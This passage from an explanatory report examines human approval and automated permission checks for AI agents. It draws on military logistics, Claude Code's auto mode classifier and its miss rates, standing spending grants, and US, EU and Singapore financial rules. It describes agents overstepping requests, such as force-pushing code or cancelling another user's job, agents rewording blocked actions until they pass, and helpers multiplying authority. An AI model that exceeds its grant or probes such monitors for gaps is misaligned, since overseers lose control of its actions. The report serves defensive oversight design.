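The 0.8% figure also has limitations. It covers only one provider's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The researchers could not always tell real actions from tests. They also had to judge each call in isolation, so they would have missed a series of individually reversible steps that together had a permanent result.

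That share may rise as agents move into other work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates the use of 177,436 published agent tools from their download counts. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

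Suppose a large organisation's agents take a million actions a day, and every irreversible one needs three approvers. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, that is 8,000 requests a day. If each approver spends two minutes on each request, approval takes 800 person-hours a day, or a hundred people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. Two minutes is a modest allowance. The people in Yan's study spent about eight seconds per decision, but they were judging things like a $12 insurance policy.

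Errors in sorting actions would make the queue longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Here, the same rate would add 9,920 requests to the 8,000, so most of the requests approvers read would not need their approval.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by a software company's employee, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Costs on this scale are a serious objection to requiring approval for a broad range of actions.

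Much of the queue arises because irreversibility alone is too broad a test. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. If a mistaken email costs $200 to put right, a check on it is worth ten cents at the starting values. Yet under the highest-single-score rule, an email that scores 3 for irreversibility would go to several approvers, however trivial its content. A sensible correction is to count irreversibility only when the permanent harm is above some minimum. If one in a hundred of the 8,000 actions passed that test, three approvers would need eight person-hours a day between them.

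### Coups, wars and commanders

A company can estimate p for parts orders from its records, but an army can't do the same for coups. One way around this is to ask how large p would have to be for a check to pay. If approvers refuse no sound actions, the rule becomes

p > c / (d·L)

Suppose a check on orders to cut a battalion's communications costs $10,000 in staff time and delay each time, catches only 13.6% of illegitimate orders, and guards against a coup that would do $100 billion of damage. The check is worth its cost if more than about one such order in 1.4 million is part of a coup. It is therefore worthwhile whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The $100 billion figure is arbitrary, but the check would still be worthwhile at either rate if the damage were $10 billion.

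Approval is useful at the steps that a coup can hardly do without and that look wrong to an informed outsider, such as isolating a loyal battalion or turning off the log of weapon releases. A coup also needs convoys and brake pads, but an officer looking at an order for brake pads can't tell that it serves a coup, so the catch rate d is close to zero and the check is worthless. If a $20 check caught half of the illegitimate orders, then with $100 billion at stake it would be worth its cost even if only one parts order in 2.5 billion served a coup, and the army would be back to approving everything.

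In a war, a wrong refusal can be as disastrous as a wrong action. If V is as large as L, even a check that takes no time or effort is worthwhile only when r is less than p·d/(1 − p). With p at 0.001 and d at 0.5, approvers could wrongly refuse no more than about one sound action in 2,000. A request that expires unanswered counts as a refusal. Requiring three signatures to intercept each incoming missile would probably fail this test. Cutting off a battalion in the army's own capital is different because a wrong refusal there usually does much less harm than a wrong approval.

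The rule is least reliable when the person giving the order is the threat. A general planning a coup would set p to zero and describe every delay as a danger to his troops, so the estimates have to come from someone outside his command. If he also approves his own orders, d is zero and the check isn't worthwhile, however large L is.

The threshold also affects the behaviour of the person giving the orders. He may shape his orders to stay under it, or he may give up on the plan because he expects the approvers to refuse. In the second case the check has worked without a refusal, so anyone who measures its benefit by counting refusals will conclude that it is a waste of money.

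*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This makes sense where approval guards against mistakes. If an agent's error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the threshold should rise tenfold. But a good record is no reason to relax approval that guards against misuse. An agent's 100,000 correct parts orders don't help predict what the general will tell it to do next, and if he tells it to carry out a coup, a more reliable agent is more likely to succeed.

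### Fixed lists and what they leave out

For actions like these, a fixed list is a better basis for approval than a calculated threshold, because it doesn't require estimating p or putting a number on the harm from a coup. A list also makes it clear that skipping a required approval is a violation rather than a difference of opinion about risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats some legal duties this way in its model, requiring human review of decisions with legal effects on a person, whatever the review costs.

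Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a small list of this kind. According to Anthropic, the automatic check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand. That option is reasonable for a programmer's own files, but it would let a general ignore the list.

The usual objection to lists, and a strong one, is that they omit new kinds of action. Economists have a similar problem with contracts, which can't cover every future event. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on work by Grossman and Hart, who argued that the key issue is then who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. If the general has that right, he can use any new method of isolating a battalion until someone amends the list. If unlisted actions go to an approver outside his command,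 he can't avoid approval by finding a new method, but the approver has more requests to review.

Sending unlisted actions to a person works only if the software notices that they are unlisted. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories and simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered that share only to 11%, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

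A list lasts longer if it describes effects instead of commands. An entry for "cut a radio link" doesn't cover a general who revokes the battalion's encryption keys or sends its radios a faulty update. An entry for any action that stops a unit from hearing from anyone outside its chain of command covers both, though someone has to judge whether a proposed action would have that effect. The entry should also cover whole plans, because an allowed action can complete a forbidden one, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out.

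## Sorting actions into tiers as they happen

A list entry for actions that cut a unit off from everyone outside its chain of command is useful only if something checks each proposed action against it. Software called the sorter assigns each action to a tier. It can apply fixed rules, calculate a risk score from current conditions, or have a separate AI model judge the action.

### Rules, scores and models

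A fixed rule checks a definite feature of an action, such as its type, target or amount. "Approve orders under $500 from listed suppliers" is a fixed rule. Rules take almost no computing power, give the same result every time, and anyone can read them in advance to see what the agent may do. But they match the form of an action, which may not reveal its effect. In Claude Code, for example, a programmer can require a prompt for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that the rule won't match if the agent writes the same command with an extra option in the middle.

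A risk score adapts to the situation. The idea has a military history as risk-adaptive access control, which governs access to classified information. Traditional systems release a document only to someone with the right clearance and a need to know, even if the refusal will harm troops under fire. In a US National Security Agency presentation, *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, McGraw (2009) asked whether accomplishing a mission can matter more than preserving the security controls on information. NIST's glossary entry, *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, defines such a system as one that weighs the user's identity, the mission's need and the security risk.

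An undated concept paper, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, describes how a system could decide whether to release a document to someone. The system estimates the risk based on the person's trustworthiness, the security of their equipment and the threats around them, then compares it with the limit for that document. If the risk is acceptable, the policy may still require proof of operational need. If the risk is too high, the policy determines whether need can outweigh it and how strong the need must be, and a supervisor may have to vouch for the request. The system records the decision and uses it to improve later ones.

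For the logistics agent, a score could require live approval for a convoy normally covered by a standing grant if it travels after dark, or after an ambush on a nearby road. *RATION* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It derives limits from records of similar past tasks, adds constraints from the user's request, and tracks risk as the agent works. In its example, the user has authorized one email address, so the monitor blocks messages to any other. It also intervenes when the agent has made more changes than the task should need. Limits drawn from past tasks fit routine work best, since an emergency may require many more changes than usual.

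A separate model can judge actions that no rule describes, but it has to judge whether someone permitted the action rather than whether the action looks harmful. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote fifty scenarios with four versions each. Within each scenario, the operation stayed the same, including the amount and the recipient, and only the evidence of permission changed. A refund might be allowed while a delegation was active and forbidden after someone revoked it. Two of the eight reviewing systems they tried judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for unsafe content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because a refund contains nothing unsafe.

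A system should sort actions using rules first, then scores, then the model, and send whatever remains uncertain to a person. Rules settle the clear cases with little computation, scores move an action to a stricter tier when conditions are bad, and the slower model handles only the remaining cases. A later step should be able to make an earlier answer stricter but not lift a prohibition.

### Keeping prohibitions out of the score

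A scoring system trades one consideration against another, which is useful for convoys but dangerous when an action should be prohibited whatever the need. Suppose a sorter gives cutting a battalion's communications a risk of 90 out of 100 and allows it when the operational need is higher. If the general reports that the enemy is listening and enters a need of 95, the sorter calculates correctly and the battalion still loses its communications. The RAdAC paper allows a policy to prevent this with a fixed rule inside the scoring system that forbids need from outweighing chosen risks.

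Repeated attempts are another reason to block forbidden actions with a rule rather than rely on a model to catch them. If a model misses 1% of forbidden actions and an agent tries 100 different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the misses are independent. A rule that blocks the action's target stops all 100 because it doesn't depend on the wording.

A prohibition also needs to be stored somewhere more durable than the conversation. Claude Code's automatic check treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule. An administrator's deny rules take effect before the model reads anything, and no user can override them. The model also applies softer block rules,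 but a programmer can add exceptions that override these, including those set by the organisation.

A rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same command worded differently, so the best place for a prohibition is where the effect occurs. For the battalion, this could be the server that issues radio keys, which would block any attempt to revoke more than one key without the required signatures. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends that servers offering tools to agents leave such decisions to a dedicated authorization server. One office can then maintain the policy for every tool, and the army can choose an office outside the general's command.

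### Labels for tools

An organisation could simplify sorting by labelling each tool once, for instance as able to delete or spend, and assigning every use of it to the same tier. The bans that Yan simulated relied on such labels, and Yan also tested how well a language model writes them. For the test, three people independently labelled 120 of 538 tools from 36 servers. They recorded what each tool can do, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Their agreement was 0.88 for the actions and 0.89 for the other two questions, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

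Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it:

| What the model had to match | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Every action label for the tool | 69.0% |
| The main action only | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity of the data | 77.8% |
| Effects beyond the user | 86.9% |

The model got every action label right for 72.5% of the 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for a search for words such as "delete". Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher. But all the tool descriptions came from ordinary developers, and none were written to mislead the model.

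Even a perfect label would describe the tool, not the particular call. Yan's model reads a tool's name, description and input format, but not the values the agent fills in. The logistics agent might have one tool that can renew the key for one radio or revoke the keys of a whole battalion. Labeling the tool for its most dangerous use would require several officers to approve every renewal, while labeling it for its most common use would let the agent cut off the battalion's radios under a standing grant.

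The label works better as a starting point. Each call starts in the tier for the tool's most dangerous use, and a fixed check on the call can lower the tier, for instance if the call affects only one radio's key and that radio is on the list of missing equipment. Even the full details of a call may not be enough to sort it. In the scenarios of Jing and colleagues, the same refund to the same customer can be allowed on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday. The sorter therefore also needs the current standing grants and the rolling total of what the agent has already done.

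### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a setting in which Claude Code mostly stops asking the user for permission and lets software decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order in which an action passes through it:

1. Tools on a fixed allowlist go ahead because they can't change anything. They include reading files and searching text. The user's own narrow permissions also apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones that would let the agent run any code.
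2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the project's version history lets the user review them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Allowlisted actions and project edits have standing approval, so the classifier doesn't have to check most of what the agent does. The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the same model receives the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. This second stage removes most of the false alarms, and running it only on flagged actions saves computation.

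The classifier is instructed to judge what an action does rather than how the command looks. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the program. If the agent chains several commands together, the classifier has to treat them as one action. More than twenty default rules block actions such as permanent deletion, sending data outside, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. The rules on logs and permissions fit the principle that disabling a check deserves a strict tier.

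In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. Auto mode would block this, because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else. The same reasoning would stop the logistics agent from isolating the wrong battalion when two call signs look alike.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and agents that do more than the user asked. Its list of threats also includes planted instructions and models that pursue their own goals, but not illegitimate orders from the user.

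### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These are the developer's own figures, and the classifier's most important miss rate, 17%, comes from the smallest set, which has 52 actions. If the classifier missed 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 9% to 30%.

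The interval accounts only for random variation, not for how the sample was chosen or used. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

How good the results are in practice depends on how often dangerous actions occur. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous. The rates in the table then give these numbers:

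| Per 10,000 calls | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Sound actions blocked | 849 | 40 |

With both stages, auto mode catches about 8 dangerous actions per 10,000 calls, misses about 2 and blocks about 40 sound ones. Roughly five of every six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one sound action in 250. If 100 of those calls were dangerous instead of about 10, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct. Adding the second stage lets through one more dangerous action per 10,000 calls but avoids blocking about 800 sound ones.

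This tradeoff is good for a programmer because a wrong block does little harm. The agent sees the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. The tradeoff is also acceptable for parts orders. For weapon releases, two misses in ten would be intolerable, so a rule should send every release to its approvers without consulting a model.

Anthropic similarly calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every command carefully. In August 2026, after further tests against human reviewers, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

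### Vague consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written earlier as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request concerns the same code but doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

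Yan also cites AmPermBench, a stress test of auto mode, which found that automated permission systems missed some escalations when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

The same error could happen in the brigade. Suppose an officer approves cutting off a captured radio on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent proposes cutting off a battalion. A sorter that looks for signs of approval will find one, because the record contains a recent approval for a disconnection on the same network, for the same stated reason. The sorter has to check whether the officer approved disconnecting this unit, at this time, with these effects.

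The current rules for auto mode, in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, require that kind of precision. To lift a block, a user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers only one action unless the user has clearly granted a standing permission. The rules are sound, but a model still has to apply them to ordinary language, and that step failed in the tests. The exact intent in the UT Austin design avoids this problem because software can compare an approved target with a proposed one without interpreting anything.

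### When the sorter is unsure or fails

A classifier that returns no answer must not let the action through. Otherwise, anyone who could crash it could get any action approved. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code denies an action when the classifier's reply is unreadable or never arrives. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. This limit stops an agent from rewording a blocked action until it passes.

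Organisations should count failures separately from refusals. Jing and colleagues asked a small model to give its decision along with the relevant policy requirements and evidence, and in repeated runs it produced no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. Each failure blocked the operation, which made the model look very safe. In one run, no forbidden operation went ahead, but the model had refused only 22 of the 80, and malformed answers had stopped the other 58. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went through. When the researchers forced the answers into a fixed format, lawful completions rose to 71 and forbidden ones stayed at zero, so counting only forbidden completions would not have revealed the problem.

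An uncertain answer should send the action to a person, but the model in Yan's test rarely reported low confidence, even when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that would trigger a human review. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels between runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. For high-consequence actions, running the sorter several times and treating differing labels as a sign of uncertainty may therefore work better than relying on the confidence it reports.

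Requiring two models to agree before approving a request can cause many more wrong refusals. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access policies, the best model that Jing and colleagues tested made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Adding a second reviewer removed the wrong approval but also refused 171 lawful requests. The extra check might be worthwhile for weapon releases, but it would make no sense for spare parts.

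Sending every unsorted action to a person can also fail, because if the classifier breaks down, a headquarters might suddenly have thousands of requests to read. The fixed rules should keep running without the classifier, so that brake pads still move and prohibited actions stay blocked. The organisation can decide in advance which of the remaining actions wait and which have a safe substitute, such as revoking only the captured radio's key.

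### Who supplies the facts

Sorting actions correctly depends on accurate facts, and the agent is a bad source for the facts that decide the tier. Surapani and colleagues write that the agent planning a task is not an inherently trusted decision-maker. It may be mistaken about what a command will affect, or it may have read planted instructions.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, removing the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. Without the explanations, the agent's claims that a target is safe or that the user has already agreed can't influence the classifier's decision. Anthropic removes the results, such as the text of a web page, because attackers can hide instructions in them. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back in, the classifier did worse on the overreach test. Giving it only the actions, without the user's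 messages, produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Leaving material out can deprive the classifier of facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic later changed the software to collect some of the missing facts itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. According to Anthropic, auto mode also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

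The person who wants the action is no better a source. The RAdAC paper observes that commanders may understand the local effects of releasing information but not the effects on the whole organisation. A commander under pressure can misjudge these honestly, and some officials will describe an action falsely to get it into a lower tier. For the logistics agent, the army could take the main facts from records that neither the agent nor the general controls:

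| Fact that affects the tier | Weak source | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| How many people lose contact | The agent's description | The network's register of radio keys |
| Whether the enemy has a radio | The general's order | A report from the unit that lost it |
| Whether the cut is maintenance | The label on the request | A schedule fixed before the request |
| Where the battalion is | The agent's summary | Position data held by another command |

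Auto mode has no comparable protection against its own user, who can lift most of its blocks with a specific request. If the general were the user, he could name the battalion, the network and the hour, and his order would count as clear consent. Only the unconditional blocks and the administrator's deny rules would still apply, and he could order the deny rules removed if the administrator reported to him.

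## Standing grants and financial approval limits

In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can authorize a specific action by requesting it precisely. A standing grant must also be precise, but someone has to write it before the actions it covers exist. It must describe a class of actions clearly enough that software can check each one against it without guessing what the writer meant.

### The parts of a sound grant

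A sound grant has seven parts, and each prevents a different failure:

| Part | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Named actions | An agent that may order parts also signs a repair contract |
| Limit per action | One mistake uses up the whole budget |
| Rolling total | Small orders add up to a large loss |
| Permitted targets | Money or goods go to a stranger |
| Expiry date | The permission outlasts the need for it |
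| No passing on of more authority than the holder received | The agent gains power by starting helpers |
| Revocation | Actions continue after someone has found a problem |

A limit on each action does little to control spending without a limit on the total. An agent that may spend $2,000 per order and places one order a second could spend $120,000 in a minute. The limit on the total should cover a rolling period, such as any 24 hours, because if it resets at midnight, the agent can spend a full day's allowance at 11:59 p.m. and another two minutes later.

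Agents often start other agents to help with a task, so a grant has to cover how they pass on authority. Suppose an agent with a daily spending limit of $20,000 starts five helpers and gives each a copy of its grant. The six agents can then spend $120,000 a day together without any of them exceeding its limit. The helpers should all draw on the original $20,000, and the agent should be able to give a helper less authority than it holds, such as permission to buy only brake pads.

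Authority is harder to revoke from software than from a person. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* points out that a person who loses authority mid-task stops, while an autonomous agent with no escalation path continues. The server that executes the agent's actions therefore has to check before each one that the grant is still valid. If the agent carries a credential that works for an hour, revoking the grant may have no effect for up to an hour.

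The same threat model treats as a separate question whether the person who signed a grant can still revoke or redirect it when the agent acts. In an army, that officer may be dead, captured or out of contact. A grant can name a deputy, and it can lapse when nobody who can revoke it is reachable. But if a grant for spare parts lapsed immediately, the enemy could stop the brigade's supplies by jamming its headquarters, so a reduced limit for a day before the lapse is probably better.

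Changing a grant while the agent works is harder still. The Business Times opinion piece on human oversight reports that a senior banker, when asked about adjusting an agent's mandate on the spot as circumstances shift, said this was hard and would take more study. Until someone finds a good method, short expiry dates are a crude substitute because they force a person to reconsider the terms regularly.

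### A complete grant for spare parts

Here is what the brigade's supply officer might sign for the logistics agent. The figures are invented.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | The brigade's logistics agent, under its own credential |
| Grantor | The supply officer, who may commit $200,000 a month |
| Actions | Order parts from the army's catalogue; cancel or reduce its own orders. Custom-made parts, radio equipment and weapon parts are excluded |
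| Condition | The depot's stock record shows the part below its reorder level |
| Limit per action | $2,000 an order, including delivery |
| Rolling totals | $20,000 in any 24 hours and $150,000 in any 30 days, counting the order under review |
| Targets | Suppliers on the contracting office's list, delivering to the brigade's two depots. The agent can't change the list, a supplier's bank details or an address |
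| Expiry | 30 days after signature, with no automatic renewal |
| Passing on | Helpers may order only within the same limits and totals, and can't start helpers of their own |
| Revocation | The supply officer, a named deputy or the contracting office can each revoke the grant alone. The ordering server checks its status before every order and recalls orders that suppliers haven't shipped |
| Anything else | Waits for live approval by the duty officer |

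The 30-day total limits the agent to $150,000 of spending before someone has to renew the grant, whereas the daily total alone would allow $600,000. If a dishonest supplier tricked the agent into paying 20% above the market price on every order, the brigade would lose at most $25,000.

The stock condition stops the agent from ordering parts merely by claiming that the brigade needs them. It works only if the agent can't edit the stock record, so depot staff should enter what arrives and what leaves.

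Any of three offices can revoke this grant, but only one can issue it. That imbalance makes sense for brake pads because a mistaken revocation causes only a few days' delay. It would be a bad arrangement for an agent that intercepts missiles, because any one office could disarm the defence by revoking the grant.

### Signing limits and separate payers

Companies have long written standing grants for human employees, usually called delegated authority. The board lets the chief executive commit the firm up to some amount, the chief executive lets each director commit less, and so on down the hierarchy. No one can delegate more authority than they have. For example, a clerk might sign for up to $1,000, a manager for up to $25,000 and a director for up to $250,000, while the board decides anything larger.

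A well-written limit applies to the whole commitment. Otherwise a manager with a $25,000 limit could sign a five-year lease at $20,000 a year, because each yearly payment is below the limit.

Signing limits don't stop a clerk from sending $1,000 at a time to a fake supplier. Firms therefore divide each purchase among three employees, so that a clerk would need a colleague's help to steal. One employee places the order, another records the delivery, and a third pays only if the order, the delivery record and the invoice match.

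An army could lose this protection by giving all three jobs to the logistics agent. Dividing the jobs among three agents wouldn't fully restore it if they ran on the same model and read the same messages from suppliers, since one planted instruction might fool them all. The grant for ordering should therefore exclude payment, and the payment software should rely on the depot staff's records.

### US purchasing thresholds

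The US government's limits are public law. A contracting officer, who can bind the government to a contract, holds a written certificate that states the limits of this authority. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, then uses two amounts to decide how much procedure a purchase needs. An inflation adjustment raised both on 1 October 2025:

| Threshold | Before | After | What normally changes above it |
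|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-purchase | $10,000 | $15,000 | The buyer has to seek competition |
| Simplified acquisition | $250,000 | $350,000 | Fuller contracting procedures apply |

At or below the micro-purchase threshold, an employee with a government purchase card can usually buy something without competing quotes if the price is reasonable. Construction has a much lower micro-purchase limit of $2,000, because federal wage rules apply to larger construction contracts. A grant for an agent may likewise need different limits for different named actions. Federal rules also forbid splitting a purchase to stay under a threshold.

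The limits rise for purchases that support a military contingency operation or the response to certain attacks and disasters. The micro-purchase threshold rises to $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside, and the simplified acquisition threshold rises to $1 million inside and $2 million outside. The head of the agency decides whether a purchase qualifies, so the buyer can't obtain a higher limit just by calling the purchase urgent.

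An army could set wartime limits for its logistics agent in the same way. It would choose the higher amounts in peacetime, when nobody is pressing for them, and let an official outside the general's command decide when they apply. If the general could declare the emergency himself, he could avoid the ordinary limits whenever he wanted.

### European payments without authentication

Purchasing thresholds usually stay fixed for years. European payment rules go further and tie some limits to measured fraud.

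An online payment in the EU normally needs strong customer authentication. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets payment providers skip this step for some payments.

Article 16 covers remote payments of up to €30 each. The payer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication must also either total no more than €100 or number no more than five, depending on which limit the provider applies.

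Suppose a customer makes a series of €30 payments and the provider uses the €100 limit. The fourth payment can go ahead without authentication because the earlier ones add up to €90. By the fifth, they add up to €120, so the customer has to authenticate. The total can exceed the limit because the text, read literally, counts only earlier payments. The excess hardly matters when each payment is €30, but the logistics agent's grant avoids it by counting the order under review.

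Authentication also resets the count, however little time has passed. An army could likewise let an officer's live approval reset an agent's rolling total, but the officer would need to review the earlier orders first. Otherwise the agent could get a fresh allowance by submitting one harmless order for approval.

Article 18 allows larger payments without authentication if the provider's fraud rate is low enough:

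| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. Suppose it handles €1 billion in remote card payments and €500,000 of that is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is then 0.05%, so it can exempt payments up to €250. If fraud falls to €100,000, the limit rises to €500. If fraud grows to €700,000, the provider qualifies only for the €100 limit, and above €1.3 million it doesn't qualify at all.

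Besides having a low rate, the provider must analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware, a known fraud pattern or an abnormal location. The regulation therefore combines a general permission, earned over months, with a check on each payment.

If the rate exceeds a limit, the provider has to tell its regulator immediately, but it loses that exemption only after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It regains the exemption after one quarter back within the limit. Auditors review the figures every year, and an outside auditor has to do so in the first year and at least every three years afterwards.

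The provider also has its own reason to be careful. Under EU payment law, an honest payer doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorized payment if the payer's provider doesn't require authentication. A firm that uses its exemptions recklessly therefore pays for some of the resulting fraud, whereas a general who widens an agent's grant bears no comparable loss.

The fraud rate is a poor model for agents because it includes payments that customers authenticated, which can hide a high fraud rate among the exempt ones. If all €500,000 of fraud in the example occurred in €100 million of exempt payments, the fraud rate for those payments would be 0.5%, ten times the provider's official rate. An organisation that wants to widen an agent's grant should measure errors separately for the actions that nobody approved.

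A 2022 amendment to the regulation changed the rules for viewing account information but not these payment limits. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which requires the European Banking Authority to draft new technical standards for authentication. The exemptions may change when those standards replace the current ones.

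### Why a good record can't justify every grant

The supply officer could use the same method for spare parts. If errors stay below 0.1% of spending for three months, the limit per order could rise from $2,000 to $3,000. If they go above 1%, the limit could fall to $500. The method suits this work because orders are frequent, depot staff soon notice a wrong delivery, and no single error does much damage. Payment fraud also gets noticed, because customers complain when money disappears.

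Rare disasters provide too little data to establish a low error rate. After *n* actions without an error, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, assuming that the actions are independent and the error rate is constant. Showing that fewer than one parts order in 1,000 is wrong therefore takes about 3,000 correct orders, or four months at 25 orders a day. If the army cuts a battalion's communications once a month, collecting the same amount of evidence would take 250 years.

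Even then, no one could use the record to predict the next commander's orders. The European rule also reduces a provider's permissions only after losses appear in the figures. That is tolerable when the losses are €250 each, but an army can't wait for a successful coup before tightening a grant. Battalion communications should stay outside the agent's standing grants, however good its record.

### Singapore's framework for financial agents

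Finance has begun to adapt these limits to AI agents. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework with banks and technology companies, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so no bank has to follow it.

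SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that work from a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence:

- Agent identity confirms that the action comes from a registered agent, before any other check.
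- The controls repository holds the rules, which come from the institution's policies, regulation, the terms of the product and the customer's own mandate.
- The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses an outcome.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

The engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which according to Fintech News Singapore means letting it proceed while flagging it for monitoring. In this scheme, a standing grant works through automatic execution. No person has to approve each payment, but the software still checks it against the grant. An institution should use "observe" sparingly, since monitoring a payment doesn't recover the money.

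Institutions can install the checkpoint in two ways. The agent can produce the record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests that an existing agent sends to outside systems. The gateway looks safer when the agent might be mistaken or under an attacker's influence, because it works from the actual request rather than the agent's description. But the request may not include the reason for the payment, so a bank might reasonably use both.

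The framework includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and other firms. In payments and treasury work, agents carry out routine transactions within preset mandates. The examples demonstrate how to apply SAFR but don't establish how many wrong payments it would stop. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has since released an open-source version of the framework for firms to experiment with.

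The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said in November 2026 that an agent's instructions should specify the actions it can take, with any limits and conditions, and that controls should get stronger as the agent's discretion and impact grow. He also warned customers not to give agents their login details. A login is a poor grant because it usually carries most of the customer's own authority, and the bank can't tell whether the customer or the agent is using it.

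MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol to replace such arrangements. Through it, a bank would learn who an agent represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes a planned trial with corporate treasury agents. In the trial, the company sets its agent's mandate, the bank sets the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, and a payment has to satisfy both the company's and the bank's requirements.

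This separation would help the brigade. The general's staff could write the agent's mandate, and an office outside his command could run the server that accepts or refuses the agent's instructions. A mandate to silence the battalion would then have no effect unless the other office's controls also allowed it.

### What people do when they write their own rules

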